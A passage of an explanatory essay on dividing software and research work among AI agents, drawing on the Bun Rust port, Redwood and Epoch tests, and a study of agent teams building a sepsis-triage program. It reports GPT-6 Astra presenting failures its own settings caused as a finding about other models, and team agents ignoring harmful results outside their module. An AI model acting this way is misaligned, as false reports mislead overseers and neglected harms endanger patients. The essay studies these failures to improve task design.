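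Splitting the work was only one reason for this success. Sumner wrote the original Bun and had already ported a similar program between languages, so he knew where to expect problems. He also used an unreleased model from Anthropic, which owns Bun and therefore benefits if the project looks successful. Finishing in 11 days helped too, because the old program hardly changes in that time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, human rewrites often overrun because the old program keeps gaining features, so a nine-month job can take more than two years. But Sumner got much of his speed by dividing the work among dozens of agents.

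### Easy to check or easy to split?

Ryan Greenblatt offers another explanation for such results in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). An agent can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. It may often choose badly, but it can see the result and try again. Easy checks also help during training. Greenblatt estimated that agents' 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be four times as long.

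He tried this himself on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the agents tended to set bad priorities and stop too early, but repeated attempts made up for a lot of these problems.

The projects here are both easy to check and easy to split, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A newcomer to a software rewrite can pick a failing test, look up what the old program does, fix the new one and run the tests again. They could make progress this way in a few days without understanding the whole program. A project that would take one person years may therefore consist of jobs that take days, and finishing it doesn't prove that an agent can manage years of connected work.

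In another of Greenblatt's tests, agents worked on an AI research task that was also easy to check, but they made only between a few days' and a bit over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking was therefore not enough for them to do well. The task may also have been harder because it involved improving something that people had already optimised well. Greenblatt also expects agents to struggle with software whose parts run at the same time on several machines, since programmers find it hard to build through small improvements.

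For easily checked software tasks at the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted 50% horizons of years to decades but 90% horizons of hours or days. That gap is wider than the constant failure rate Ord suggested would produce. With a constant rate, an agent's 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times its 90% horizon (log 0.5 ÷ log 0.9 ≈ 6.6), so a 50% horizon of one working year would come with a 90% horizon of nearly eight weeks. The likely reason for the wider gap is that some projects contain one part that agents can't do, and finishing all the other parts doesn't help.

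### Work at Epoch

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which has no old program to copy. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result against a list of what they would require from an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

A model can score 65% and still rarely complete a whole task. By the formula pⁿ, a model that met each of ten requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. The true chance may be higher, because a model's failures probably cluster in certain tasks. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

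Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart. But it could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed basic charts from the tests and now partly automates making them. These results fit the idea that work is easier to hand over when its goals are clear.

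When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, when its own settings had caused them. The same model set up the experiment and interpreted the results, so dividing the work can't have caused the mistake. Poor judgement is the likelier explanation, and splitting the work differently wouldn't necessarily fix that. But a harness that gave the two steps to different agents could easily cause the same error, because whoever interprets an experiment has to know how it was set up.

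Hong's later tests suggest the same. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models also relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A harness that uses the same model to choose between finished pieces may therefore keep the worse one.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

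A team of agents can also fail at a task that one of them could do alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model. The manager split the task into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a folder of files but couldn't message each other.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose a compromise.

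With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Agents often kept to their own module even when they saw a harmful result.

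Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This fits the idea that responsibility had become too diffuse in the teams, but it's only a correlation. The agents' behaviour was also labelled by another Claude model that had been given the outcome of each run, which could have affected its labels.

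Group chats and reviews of each module didn't reliably help. Reviewers on the Bun port could compare each new file with the old one, but reviewers of a single module in the sepsis program had no reference for the whole. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the finished system, with authority to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points. Checking the whole system is still a subtask, but whoever does it has to see all the parts.

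The results were less clear for a program that recommends news articles. Teams' programs again recommended more misinformation than single agents' programs did, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the agents' testing and repairs explained the difference consistently for only one model. The study also tests teamwork harshly, because one agent could write either program alone and splitting the job into eight modules added unnecessary boundaries. The two goals also conflicted, so some teams may have kept closer to the budget rather than done worse work.

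### A test for splitting a task

Before splitting a task, a developer can put four questions to the planned pieces:

1. Can someone write down now how to tell whether each piece is finished? If people have to see a result before they know what they want, build a rough version first.
2. How much does each piece need to know about the others? If a normal change to one would often force a change to another, keep them together.
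3. How long would a capable newcomer need to take over a half-finished piece? If catching up takes most of their time, the piece needs better notes or a single worker from start to finish.
4. Who will test the assembled result, and can they change any part of it? If nobody has that job, passing every separate test means little.

Bun's port did well on the first three questions because the old program supplied the answers, and on the fourth because Sumner watched all of it. The salon's price list and photo gallery do well too. The calendar, deposits and reminders fail the second question, so one worker should build them together, even if that takes three weeks. The waiting list fails the first, so the programmer should give the receptionist a crude version to try before writing any subtasks for it.
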